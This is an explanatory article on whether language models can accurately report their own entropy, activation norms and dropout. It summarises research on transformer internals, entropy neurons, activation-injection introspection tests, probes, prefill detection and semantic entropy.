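# Can language models report their own entropy, activation norms and dropout, and would it help after deployment?

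## What entropy, activation norms and dropout are inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes probabilities for the next word. The engineers who run it can log any number it computes, and some of these numbers describe the computation rather than the subject of the conversation. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next words. Activation norms measure the size of its internal vectors. Dropout is a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, and a log can record whether it was on and which parts it disabled. Researchers have begun to ask whether a model can report such quantities correctly, and whether that would help anyone.

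After getting an answer from a deployed chatbot, a user could ask how uncertain its last prediction was, how large its activations were, and whether dropout was on. Each question has a true answer. The uncertainty is a number, such as 0.67 nats (a unit of entropy), for a single token, which is a word or piece of a word. The activations have many thousands of lengths, so the second question has a single number as its answer only if the user specifies a layer and a token. Dropout was almost certainly off.

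### One forward pass

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) first defines a language model informally as a collection of probability distributions, one for each possible preceding string of text. Each distribution gives the probability of every symbol that could come next. A forward pass is one run of the computation that produces such a distribution.

A tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The network looks up each token in a table to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every later step adds its output. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model of that name, lists a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens and vectors of 6,656 numbers.

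The model then applies 78 layers, each with two steps. The first step, attention, brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector. In this model, attention reaches back only 512 tokens in five of every six layers and covers the whole text in the sixth. The second step, a feed-forward network, processes each token's vector separately. Before each step, a normalisation layer (RMSNorm in this model) rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size, and the step works from that copy. Each step adds its output to the token's residual stream, so the stream has changed 156 times after the last layer. An activation is any vector that the network computes along the way, for one token at one layer.

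At the top the network compares the final vector with the table entry for every token in the vocabulary and gets one raw score for each. These 200,019 scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

p_i = e^(l_i) / Σ_j e^(l_j)

A separate piece of software, the sampler, then draws one token from the distribution and appends it to the text, and the next pass begins. A 300-token reply therefore involves 300 distributions, each with its own entropy. By the time the model has started to answer a question about its "last prediction", it has already made several more.

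### Entropy, surprise and temperature

Next-token entropy is a single number that summarises the whole distribution:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits (2, 0, 0), the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the entropy is about 0.67 nats. The entropy would be 0 if the model were certain of one token, and log 3, or about 1.10, if all three were equally likely. The maximum grows with the size of the vocabulary, and for Microsoft's it is about 12.2. Entropy is easier to picture as the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty, which is e raised to the entropy. For 0.67 nats, that is a little under two.

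A chat model's entropy is usually near zero when it reads its own writing. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, token by token. The median was 0.02 nats on the model's own chat replies, which is close to certainty, and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text, which is equivalent to between five and six equally likely options. A model that always answered "very low" when a user asked about its entropy would therefore be right about most of its own tokens, even with no access to the real values. A fair test needs predictions whose entropy varies, and it must check whether the reports rise and fall with the logged values.

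A model can also have low entropy and be wrong, for example when it puts 99% of its probability on the wrong surname. High entropy may only mean that several wordings would work equally well.

Entropy describes the model's probability distribution before the next token appears. Surprise, a closely related quantity, is minus the log of the probability the model had given to the token that then appeared. In the three-token example, the most likely token has a surprise of 0.24 nats and each of the others has 2.24. The average of these values, weighted by probability, is the entropy. Surprise can also be calculated for text the model did not write, such as a user's typing error, because the model makes a prediction at that point too.

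Sampling temperature is easy to confuse with both. It is a sampler setting, T, that divides every logit before the softmax. At T = 2 the logits (2, 0, 0) become (1, 0, 0), and the entropy of the distribution that the sampler draws from rises to 0.98 nats. At T = 0.5 it falls to 0.18. The network produces the same logits in both cases. Anyone who logs entropy therefore has to say whether they measured it before or after applying the temperature. The usual convention is T = 1, which leaves the logits unchanged. Ordinarily the network never receives T as an input, and the setting leaves a trace only in the sampled tokens, which anyone can read.

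### Activation norms

The norm of an activation is its length as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

‖x‖ = √(x_1² + x_2² + … + x_n²)

The norm of a vector is its length, so (3, 4, 0, 0) has norm 5. Entropy is calculated from the model's output, once for each prediction, while norms can be calculated for every token at many points in the network. In Microsoft's model, each token's residual stream has 157 versions, which are the starting vector and the results of 156 additions. A conversation of 1,000 tokens therefore has 157,000 residual stream norms, plus those of the separate outputs of attention and the feed-forward networks. Asking a model how large its activations were has no single answer unless the question specifies which activations to measure and how to combine them.

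A norm also has no natural unit. A length of 5 is large or small only relative to what is typical for that layer of that model, so a user who received only the number could do nothing with it. The sensible question is whether the vector was longer than usual for its place in the model.

Normalisation complicates even that version. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared entry. The root mean square of (3, 4, 0, 0) is 2.5, so the result is (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). The vector (6, 8, 0, 0) is twice as long, but its root mean square is 5, so the result is the same. The layer then multiplies each entry by a learned factor, but the factors are the same in both cases. A step that receives only the rescaled copy therefore gets the same input whether the original length was 5 or 10. The network still retains the length, because the residual stream itself is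 not rescaled and the next addition is made to it.

### Dropout

Dropout is a procedure that developers apply while training a network. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that sets each entry of an activation to zero independently with probability p, then multiplies all entries by 1/(1−p) to compensate. The dropout mask records which entries were set to zero in one pass.

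At a rate of 0.5, dropout sets each entry of a vector to zero with probability one half and doubles the entries that remain. If the vector is (2, −1, 4, 3) and a random draw keeps only the first and last entries, the result is (4, 0, 0, 6). Over many draws, each entry is zero half the time and twice its original value the other half, so its average stays the same. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) explain in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that dropout is meant to stop features from depending too closely on one another, which makes the network more robust and less prone to overfit its training data.

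Rescaling preserves the expected value of each activation, but dropout still tends to make the vector longer, as well as setting some entries to zero. In this example, the length rises from about 5.5 to about 7.2. In general, rescaling multiplies the expected squared length by 1/(1−p). Dropout can also change the logits, and therefore the entropy. A model that reported dropout correctly might be responding to any of these side effects.

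Dropout can also be described at more than one level of detail. Whether it was on is a single bit, and the rate is a number between 0 and 1. The mask is a random pattern with one entry for every number dropout was applied to, which is far too long for a model to recite in a reply.

In ordinary use, the only level that applies is the single bit for whether dropout is on, and it is known in advance to be off. Developers switch dropout off at deployment, as Fornasiere and colleagues note, because the model's output is better without it. Many models were also trained without it. Liu and colleagues trace the decline in its use. The inventors of dropout used a rate of 0.5 in 2012, the original transformer used 0.3 according to Liu and colleagues, BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used 0.1, and the developers of LLaMA reported none. Liu and colleagues also trained BERT and two sizes of the Pythia model with and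 without dropout, in a single pass over the data, and the versions without it did better on every measure of capability. However, the largest of those models had 1.4 billion parameters, and overfitting matters least when training makes a single pass. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) cites earlier evidence that dropout still helps when data are scarce or repeated during training.

Microsoft AI, by contrast, used dropout in a much larger model, of 962 billion parameters. Its engineers applied dropout at a rate of 0.15 to each layer's output, just before the addition to the residual stream, and found that it improved their evaluations. They say that such a high rate is not standard practice, as far as they know. It may have helped partly because the training run repeated some of its data. The run went through its mathematics texts more than five times on average and its code more than twice, which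 is closer to the repeated-data setting than to a single pass. Microsoft AI does not draw that connection and credits a regularising effect that complements its other methods.

So "no" is a true answer to the chatbot user's question, whatever the model's history. A model could give that answer from general knowledge of how developers deploy neural networks.

### Self-reports and how to check them

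A self-report is a system's statement about its own internal states. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) distinguish reports based on the internal state from reports based on outside material, such as human writing about AI. They are concerned with states that nobody can verify, such as pain or desire, and propose first training models on questions about themselves that have known answers.

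Entropy, norms and dropout fit that description well, although they are not among the paper's example questions. Several of those questions, such as whether a model has a neuron for a given feature, need a good deal of interpretability research before anyone can check the model's answer, whereas entropy can be computed with a line of code. Logs don't record beliefs or feelings, so a researcher who doubts a model's report of one has nothing to check it against.

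*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) explains why the log matters. If nobody knows what happened inside the model, a correct report scores no better than a plausible invention. The true value also has to vary between trials. A model that always claims to notice something odd will catch every real alteration, and its false claims will only show up in sham trials, where it is asked the same question when nothing was altered.

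The reply about dropout has a related flaw, because it is accurate but the state of the network had no part in producing it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic treats accuracy and grounding as separate requirements. A grounded report depends causally on the state it describes. A model that correctly describes itself as a transformer because training taught it to is accurate without being grounded. Lindsey tests for grounding by injection, which means adding a chosen vector to the model's activations, leaving the text unchanged, and asking the model about its internal state. The experimenter knows the right answer, having chosen the vector, and the answer differs from trial to trial. Reports of dropout could be tested fairly in the same way by switching dropout on for some trials and off for others.

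Researchers can also read the activations directly, without asking the model, by training a small classifier called a probe. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses logistic regression, which takes an activation vector and returns the probability that a label applies, for instance that a sentence is positive in tone. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it when answering.

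A correct report could still have come from the visible text. Aoki and colleagues say that a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if an outside observer cannot reliably recover it, but the model can because its internal states encode it. An outside observer is another model or a person who sees the text but not the activations. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tests this idea with temperature. A model writes a sentence and judges the sampler's temperature, and then a different model judges it from the same prompt and sentence. If the writer has privileged access, its judgments should be more accurate. Aoki and colleagues count the sampling process among a model's internal states, which is generous because the sampler normally passes only the token it drew back to the network.

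The three quantities differ in how easily an observer could work them out. Anyone can guess that entropy is low after "The capital of France is". An activation norm at layer 40 is much harder to guess from the words, but an observer with a copy of the model could run it on the same text and compute both the norm and the entropy almost exactly, because the text and weights determine both. The definition therefore works only for observers who do not rerun the model. A dropout mask comes from a random draw, so even an observer with the text and a full copy of the model would need the random seed to reconstruct it.

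## How an internal quantity could reach the model's answer

When a user asks a chatbot how uncertain it was about a word it has already written, the network generates the reply one token at a time, like any other text. It computes each token from the last layer's vector at the current position, but the uncertainty arose at an earlier position. The reply can depend on that uncertainty only if information about it reaches the current position with enough layers left to affect the wording.

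### Three routes

Within a single position, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Whatever layer 10 adds to the residual stream is available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. Layer 9 cannot use it because it has already run.

Attention moves information between positions. At each layer, the network computes a key and a value from every token's stream. The key is a vector that indicates what kind of information the position holds, and the value is a vector that contains the information itself. For the current token, the network also computes a query. The better the query matches an earlier token's key, the more of that token's value attention adds to the current stream. The software stores earlier keys and values in a part of memory called the KV cache. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva,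 2026) states that what a position holds after one layer can reach a later position at the next layer up. Attention therefore never carries information to a lower layer.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes models that, like Microsoft's model, limit how far back attention reaches. In three of every four layers, attention covers only the previous 4,096 tokens, so a trace from further back has to use the remaining layers or pass through tokens in between.

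The third route is the text. Each token the sampler draws becomes the input to the lowest layer at the next position. Tirosh and colleagues calculate that one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. It shows which option the sampler drew, but not whether the model had given that option a probability of 99% or 40%. Text has an advantage over attention because every layer can process the new token. A model that writes "I am unsure of the date" can use that remark in every layer from then on. An outside observer can read the remark too, so the model's access to that information is no longer privileged.

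### When entropy becomes available

Entropy is computed too late to reach the model's answer by most routes. In Microsoft's 78-layer model, the next-token distribution is complete only after layer 78, when no layers remain at that position. Later positions cannot recover it through attention, because their layer 78 takes in only what the earlier position held after layer 77. A standard transformer passes only the sampled token from the top of the stack to the next step, so the exact entropy never enters a later computation.

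To report its entropy, a model has to estimate it before the output distribution is computed or reconstruct it afterwards. An estimate could form at layer 50, for example, if the residual stream there already shows whether one candidate token dominates or several are likely. Later positions could then access the estimate from layer 51 onward. It might be slightly wrong, because the remaining layers, which contain entropy neurons, can still change the distribution.

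A later position would reconstruct the value by gathering the same earlier text through attention and recomputing what the prediction must have been. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar duplication, in which an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention step, sometimes has to compute something that earlier positions also compute, because those positions compute it only at later layers, which the head cannot read from.

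Both methods are limited by the number of layers. If a trace first appears at layer 50, the model has 28 layers left to turn it into an answer, even if the trace passes through a hundred tokens on the way. Tirosh and colleagues cite evidence that, on questions that need two steps of reasoning, a model may finish the first step too late for the remaining layers to complete the second. In one experiment, copying the late result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66% of such failures.

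A model keeps nothing of its final distribution from one token to the next except the text, but the keys and values from the layers below stay in the cache. Experiments with altered activations show that models sometimes use these keys and values. The alignment researcher Felix Binder therefore makes too strong a claim in online comments on his own study of introspection, where he says that a model's inner state at one token is by default lost at the next, apart from the text. He gives this as the reason he and his co-authors study introspection within a single forward pass.

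Some newer designs remove the limit. Tirosh and colleagues propose LIFT, which gives each position a summary of the model's previous distribution as well as the sampled token. It averages the embeddings of the 1,024 most likely tokens, weighted by probability, and mixes the result into the next input. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) feeds back the final vector and the outputs of individual steps. Either design would give the lowest layer information about the model's last prediction, which a report could then use. Tirosh and colleagues tested LIFT on language modelling and reasoning in models of up to 1 billion parameters, but did not test self-reports.

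Activation norms and dropout avoid this timing problem. The length of a vector at layer 10 exists as soon as layer 10 has run, and a dropout mask at that layer takes effect immediately. But normalisation seems to remove the norm before any later step can respond to it.

### How size becomes direction

RMSNorm maps the vectors (3, 4, 0, 0) and (6, 8, 0, 0) to the same vector, so a layer that takes the normalised copy as input produces the same output for both, provided that attention brings in the same information from other tokens. If that output is (0, 0, 1, 0), the layer adds it to the original vectors, which still differ in length, giving (3, 4, 1, 0) and (6, 8, 1, 0).

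The next layer normalises again. The root mean square is now √(26/4), or about 2.55, for the first vector and √(101/4), or about 5.02, for the second:

(3, 4, 1, 0) → (1.18, 1.57, 0.39, 0)

(6, 8, 1, 0) → (1.19, 1.59, 0.20, 0)

The third entry is about twice as large in the first result as in the second. The two vectors now point in different directions, and normalisation preserves direction. In general, suppose the stream has n entries and length r, and a layer adds c to an entry that was zero. After normalisation that entry is

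c√n / √(r² + c²)

which falls as r grows. A later layer can use the entry as a gauge of the original length.

An internal quantity can reach the model's answer without any special mechanism. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) describes each layer's input as a normalised sum. If one term is unusually large, normalisation shrinks all the others.

But the gauge can be ambiguous. The vector (3, 4, 0.5, 0) is half of (6, 8, 1, 0), so its normalised third entry is also 0.20. A low reading could come from a long original vector or from a layer adding less than usual. A later layer can recover the length only if the addition is roughly constant or the stream also carries information about the addition's size.

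Some models normalise the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps instead of their inputs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes this design, and *ArchSpace* (2026) lists the same arrangement for OLMo 3. The steps in these models receive the vector at its original length, so the first half of the example does not apply. The second half still applies in a modified form, because normalised outputs have a standard size, and adding one changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one.

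### A trace at the answering position

To test whether information about activations reaches a model's answer, researchers can alter the activations and ask the model about the change. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten sentences, injected a vector into the activations of one of them and asked which it was. With the injection at layer 2 of 32, the model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The researchers had first tried a yes/no question, which was misleading because the injection made "yes" more likely by the same amount when they asked whether humans can breathe underwater.

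Hahami and colleagues then traced the signal through the model in a five-sentence version of the task. In the layer just after the injection, every attention head at the answering position increased its attention most towards the altered sentence. The answer took longer to form, as they found using the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate vector to see which token it makes most likely. The correct sentence number led in 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, compared with 20% by chance. Meanwhile, the disturbance faded from layer to layer. Injections at layer 11 or later left the model at or below chance on the ten-sentence task, which Hahami and colleagues attribute to the fading and to the small number of layers that remained.

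When a model fails to identify a change to its activations, the signal may not have reached the point where it answers, or the model may not have used it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) distinguished these cases by comparing the model's answers with a probe's. They used OLMo 3 32B, which has 64 layers. Each prompt listed nine short sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", and asked which one the experimenters had altered. In the main setting, they altered a sentence by adding a vector four times as long as a typical activation to every word in it at layer 0. Half the trials used directions associated with a concept and half used random ones. The probe predicted the altered sentence from the layer 24 activation at the last token before the answer. The model's answer was the digit from 1 to 9 with the highest logit at that same token.

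After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a small fraction of the total, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%, no better than chance. In the released base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. The information was therefore easy to decode early in training, before the model learned to give the right answer. The model learned this without post-training, the additional training that turns a base model into a chatbot. In Ferrara's masked-introspection tests, a probe could also decode information when the model's reports were unreliable.

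The model's success depended heavily on which layer received the injection. When Rubin and colleagues moved it to layer 6 at the same strength, the released model's accuracy fell to 37.7% and the probe's to 83.1%. A shortage of layers is unlikely to explain the drop, since 57 remained. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a poor score in one setting does not show that the model is generally unable to locate the change.

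Decoding did not require a trained network. With OLMo's initial random weights, the probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for a control probe trained on shuffled labels. Rubin and colleagues also tested three other random networks without a question in the prompt. With an injection eight times the typical length, probes were right 31.5% of the time just after the sentences and 21.5% of the time 256 tokens later. Blocking attention from the altered sentence completely removed the disturbance at later positions, which confirms that attention carried it there. Even random attention mixes earlier vectors into later ones, so a large enough change spreads through an untrained network. A decodable trace is therefore weak evidence that a model can monitor itself.

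The comparison between probe and model has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. A model may not use what a probe can decode. The probe also learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model received no examples. Rubin and colleagues chose the main setting after examining many others, and they scored nine possible digits instead of letting the model write freely. In the test without a question, a probe on the trained model scored about 14% when there was no injection, and the researchers could not explain why this exceeded chance. The alterations were also much larger than ordinary variation. Adding a vector four times the typical length makes an activation roughly four times as long, but a user who asks about norms wants to know about differences in normal operation.

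### Present in the layers, missing from the answer

The early OLMo checkpoint carried the information but answered at random. In other models, the information comes closer to determining the answer, but the model still outputs a denial. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a vector for a concept, such as cats or death, into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, another 64-layer model, while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked in a second turn whether the model detected an injected thought. The text was the same with and without an injection, so any effect had to come through the cached keys and values.

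When the model was simply asked the question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%, a change practically impossible to notice in sampled replies. When the prompt also included a document that explained how cached information reaches later tokens and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's injection paper, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

An earlier blog post, vgel.me's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, reported the same pattern in the same model. Injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.15% to 0.52% without the explanatory text and from 0.76% to 53% with it. With filler text of the same length instead, the injection raised the probability to only 4%, so prompt length was not the main cause.

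Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts at layers 21 to 42 and used the logit lens to trace the model's answer through the layers. "Yes" did not begin to emerge until about layer 48. The difference between trials with and without an injection was largest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. That difference then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about which concept they had injected followed a similar pattern and peaked at layers 61 and 62. The model had to identify the concept by its number in a shuffled list of nine, so a tendency to produce the concept's name could not explain this result.

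The last layers appear to suppress a correct report, but they may suppress false ones too. According to vgel.me, the probability of "yes" also rose in the late layers when there was no injection, though by less, and it ended below 1% in those runs. The post warns that the logit lens can mislead. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that decoding the concept may show only that the injected vector persists, not that the model has recognised it. The explanatory document does not reliably help. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, it raised the false alarm rate to 97% and cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

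Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three explanations for the late drop but test none of them. Post-training may discourage models from claiming unusual abilities, such claims may be improbable given the pretraining text, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to "no". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) offers some support for the post-training explanation in a different model, Gemma3-27B. It identifies late "gate" features, patterns of activity in the feed-forward networks, that promote "No" by default. An injection activates earlier features that weaken these gates. Resetting the gates to the values they have without an injection reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. The gating was much weaker in the base model. Nobody has shown that the same mechanism causes the drop in Qwen.

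### What a report needs

A model can also use a quantity in its computation without representing it in a form it can report. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows this with line lengths. Claude Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text and break its lines at about the right width, which requires information about each line's length in characters. The researchers looked for that count among the representations that the model can most readily put into words. They found no numbers there while the model was only continuing the text. When they asked the model for the count, numbers appeared there, and altering them changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same alteration did not move the line break when the model was continuing the text.

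These readily verbalised representations are a small part of an activation, accounting for 6–7% of the variance in a typical concept's vector. Replacing that part with the corresponding part of another concept's vector put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest of the vector did so in only 5%.

Entropy, norms and dropout could likewise affect the computation without being available for a report. A grounded report of any of them must meet three conditions. First, the quantity must leave a trace. For example, when a layer adds something of fixed size to a vector, the relative change depends on the vector's length. Second, the trace must reach the position where the model answers while enough layers remain to process it, which is hardest for entropy. Third, the model must have learned to connect the trace to words. Ordinary text gives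 it no direct practice, because no web page is labelled with the entropy or activation norms of the model that processes it. However, OLMo 3 learned to identify an altered sentence without any post-training.

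## Entropy: how models represent it, set it and put it into words

Some neurons in a transformer's last layer raise or lower the entropy of the next prediction while barely affecting which token ranks first. A neuron is one entry in the hidden layer of a feed-forward network, and it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active it is. Researchers noticed a few neurons in GPT-2 whose vectors were unusually long but hardly changed any logit directly, and named them entropy neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained how they work.

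### Setting entropy through the norm

Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them probably does something useful. Stolfo and colleagues found the explanation in the output matrix, the table of token vectors that the network compares with the final vector to get the logits. In GPT-2 Small, this matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but a vector can grow much longer in about a dozen directions with almost no direct effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions.

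Entropy neurons still affect the output because a normalisation layer comes just before the output matrix. Suppose the final vector is (3, 4, 0, 0) and the matrix gives the fourth entry zero weight. RMSNorm turns the vector into (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0). If an entropy neuron adds 8.66 to the fourth entry, the vector's length doubles from 5 to 10, and RMSNorm gives (0.6, 0.8, 0, 1.73). The entries that affect the logits are half as large, so every logit halves. Logits of (2, 0, 0), for example, become (1, 0, 0). The probability of the top token falls from 0.79 to 0.58 and the entropy rises from 0.67 to 0.98 nats, while the ranking of the tokens stays the same.

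In general, if the vector has length r and the neuron adds a length b in an ignored direction at right angles to it, every logit is multiplied by

r / √(r² + b²)

Setting the sampler's temperature to √(1 + b²/r²), which is 2 in the example, would give the same result. But unlike the sampler, entropy neurons change the logits themselves, so an entropy logged at T = 1 includes their effect.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activation and measured how much the model's loss (the average surprise of the correct next token) changed. They did this twice, once letting the normalisation scale adjust to the change and once holding it constant. Holding the scale constant made the effect much smaller for six entropy neurons, and in some cases removed nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy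 neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

The neurons seem to act as a hedge. The strongest one in GPT-2 Small makes correct predictions slightly worse but reduces the penalty when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues also tested this neuron on repeated text by duplicating 100-token passages, which makes the second copy very easy to predict. When they stopped the neuron from rising above its average activation in the first copy, entropy in the second copy fell by up to 70%. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that fits this pattern: entropy neurons suppress copying from the prompt in a range of models.

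If the mechanism depends on normalisation, removing normalisation should disable it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. Normalisation ordinarily divides each vector by its own spread. They made it divide by a constant instead, changing one normalisation layer at a time and training the model a little further after each change. They then fixed the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average activations. This raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the modified one.

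The modified model was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.018–0.020 to 0.034. Disabled entropy neurons probably explain only part of this overconfidence, which Baroni and colleagues consider too large for them to explain alone. A control model that kept its normalisation also had weaker entropy neurons after the same extra training, so the training itself had some effect.

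Entropy neurons make it harder for a model to report its own entropy. They act in the last layer, so a model that estimated its entropy halfway through its layers would also have to predict their adjustment. The 70% figure suggests that this adjustment can be large, though it comes from an artificial case in a small model.

### Lower entropy on the model's own text

Chat models are generally much more confident than their base models, and entropy neurons do not explain the difference. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar weights.

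G. and Lindsey report that a post-trained model's entropy is three to four times lower on its own text than on other text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's median entropies on its own chat replies and on web text differ by much more than that, but the replies and the web text differ in kind and chat format as well as author.

In a closer comparison, they had five chat models answer the same 20 questions, then had each model process all five models' answers in the same format. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, even when all five had been told to write as pirates. The difference in entropy between a model's own text and other models' text was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models of around 70 billion parameters and close to zero for models of around 2 billion. The base version of Llama showed no such difference.

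Across checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B, the gap developed during post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, its entropy was lower on its own text only when that text was in the assistant's turn. After preference training, the gap also appeared when the text was in the user's turn or had no chat format. Reinforcement learning then widened the gap. Its appearance before reinforcement learning is surprising because the first two stages do not train the model on replies it has just generated.

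Part of the explanation is that unsurprising text makes the next prediction more confident. G. and Lindsey kept the context fixed, appended one token from a chosen rank in the model's distribution, and measured the entropy of the following prediction. With H for the entropy before the token, S for the token's surprise and H′ for the entropy after it, the results roughly followed a straight line:

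(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

The fraction on the right, the relative excess, compares the token's surprise with its expected value, which is the entropy. In the three-token example with H = 0.67, the likely token has a relative excess of −0.64 and either of the others has +2.4. The slope a was similar in all conditions. The intercept β was near zero for the base model, and for the chat model when it processed web text, but strongly negative in the chat format. This means that in a chat, entropy tends to fall even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

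### Decodable but apparently unused

G. and Lindsey then looked for a representation of entropy inside the model. They took activations at layer 21 of 80, grouped them by the entropy of the model's next-token prediction and averaged each group. The averages lay along a curve ordered from low entropy to high. They found similar curves for the surprise of the latest token and for the entropy of the distribution that token came from.

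The last of these is what a user wants to know when asking how uncertain the model's "last prediction" was. One position later, with 59 layers still to run, the activations carry some information about how spread out that distribution was.

But averaging within bins hides the variation between individual tokens, so an orderly curve does not show how accurately one activation predicts one token's entropy. Some of the order may come from the kinds of words that tend to follow uncertain predictions. The curves also depend on whose text the model is processing. Even within one model and one chat format, the curve for the model's own replies ran nearly perpendicular to the curve for another model's replies, so a probe trained on other text could fail on the replies it was meant to monitor.

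G. and Lindsey next tested whether the model uses the entropy curve to set its output. They steered the activations by adding a vector pointing from the average activation towards a chosen point on the curve. If the curve controlled the output, moving along its whole range of 0.93 nats should have changed the output entropy by about that much. The output entropy changed by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. Steering along the surprise curve had a much larger effect, roughly as large as the move itself, though that test used different layers and strengths.

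So a researcher can decode entropy from a model's activations even though the model hardly uses that representation to set its entropy. The representation could still be useful for a report, just as a driver can read a fuel gauge even though moving its needle doesn't change the amount of fuel. One could test this by steering along the entropy curve and checking whether the model's description of its own uncertainty changes, but G. and Lindsey did not do so.

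They did study whether the model could report prefilling, in which someone places text at the start of the model's reply before it begins generating. When the user asked the model to think of any food and a prefill began "Haggis is", the chat model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the user had asked about haggis. This held for all eight topics they tried. The model could also state whether its reply had been prefilled. In the five topics where it reliably detected short prefills, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

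The model seems to have detected prefills by comparing the reply with its original plan, though it could in principle have used its own entropy or surprise, since prefills raise entropy. G. and Lindsey replaced the cached keys and values of the open question with those of the question about haggis, so that the stored plan matched the prefill. The probability of "prefilled" then dropped below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. They next split the effect of this replacement into a part along the entropy and surprise curves, which alone left the verdict unchanged, and a remainder, which reproduced the whole effect.

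This result covers one report in one model, and the question was about who wrote the text. Still, the activations contained a relevant signal, and the model's answer did not depend on it.

### Uncertainty about words, meanings and facts

When people ask a chatbot how uncertain it is, they rarely mean the entropy of a token. If a user asks who wrote *Hamlet* and the model is equally likely to begin its answer with "Shakespeare", "William", "It" or "The", the entropy of the first token is log 4, or 1.39 nats, which is high for a chat model. Yet every version of the answer names the same man, so the model is uncertain only about the wording.

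Semantic entropy is meant to measure uncertainty about the meaning. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The researcher samples ten answers to the same question, and a smaller language model groups them, putting two answers together if each implies the other. The entropy formula is then applied to the groups:

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If all ten answers name Shakespeare, the semantic entropy is 0, however varied their wording. If six name Shakespeare and four name Marlowe, it is 0.67 nats. This quantity belongs to a set of possible answers, and no single forward pass computes it. A model asked to state its semantic entropy would have to estimate what it would have said on other occasions.

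Verbalised confidence is the probability, stated by the model in words or numbers, that its answer is right. For the *Hamlet* question it should be close to 100%, despite the high token entropy. If a model always gives the same wrong answer in the same words, its token entropy and semantic entropy are both zero, but its stated confidence should be low.

A model's token entropy can also be far lower than the entropy of the chance event it is asked to simulate. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 to flip a coin and reply with only the result. It answered "heads" every time, and its token entropy averaged 0.0002 bits, compared with 1 bit (0.69 nats) for a fair coin. Asking for a fair coin raised the average only to 0.0083 bits. When they asked it to roll a die, the model always answered "4", with an entropy of 0.28 bits, compared with 2.58 for a real die.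 The model's values may be slight underestimates, because the provider shows only the 20 most likely tokens.

If the user then asked how certain the model was, it could truthfully answer that it was almost certain to write "heads", or that a real coin would have come up heads half the time. Semantic entropy would not help, because every sample would be "heads". Any test of entropy reports has to make clear that the question is about the model's choice of token, not the coin.

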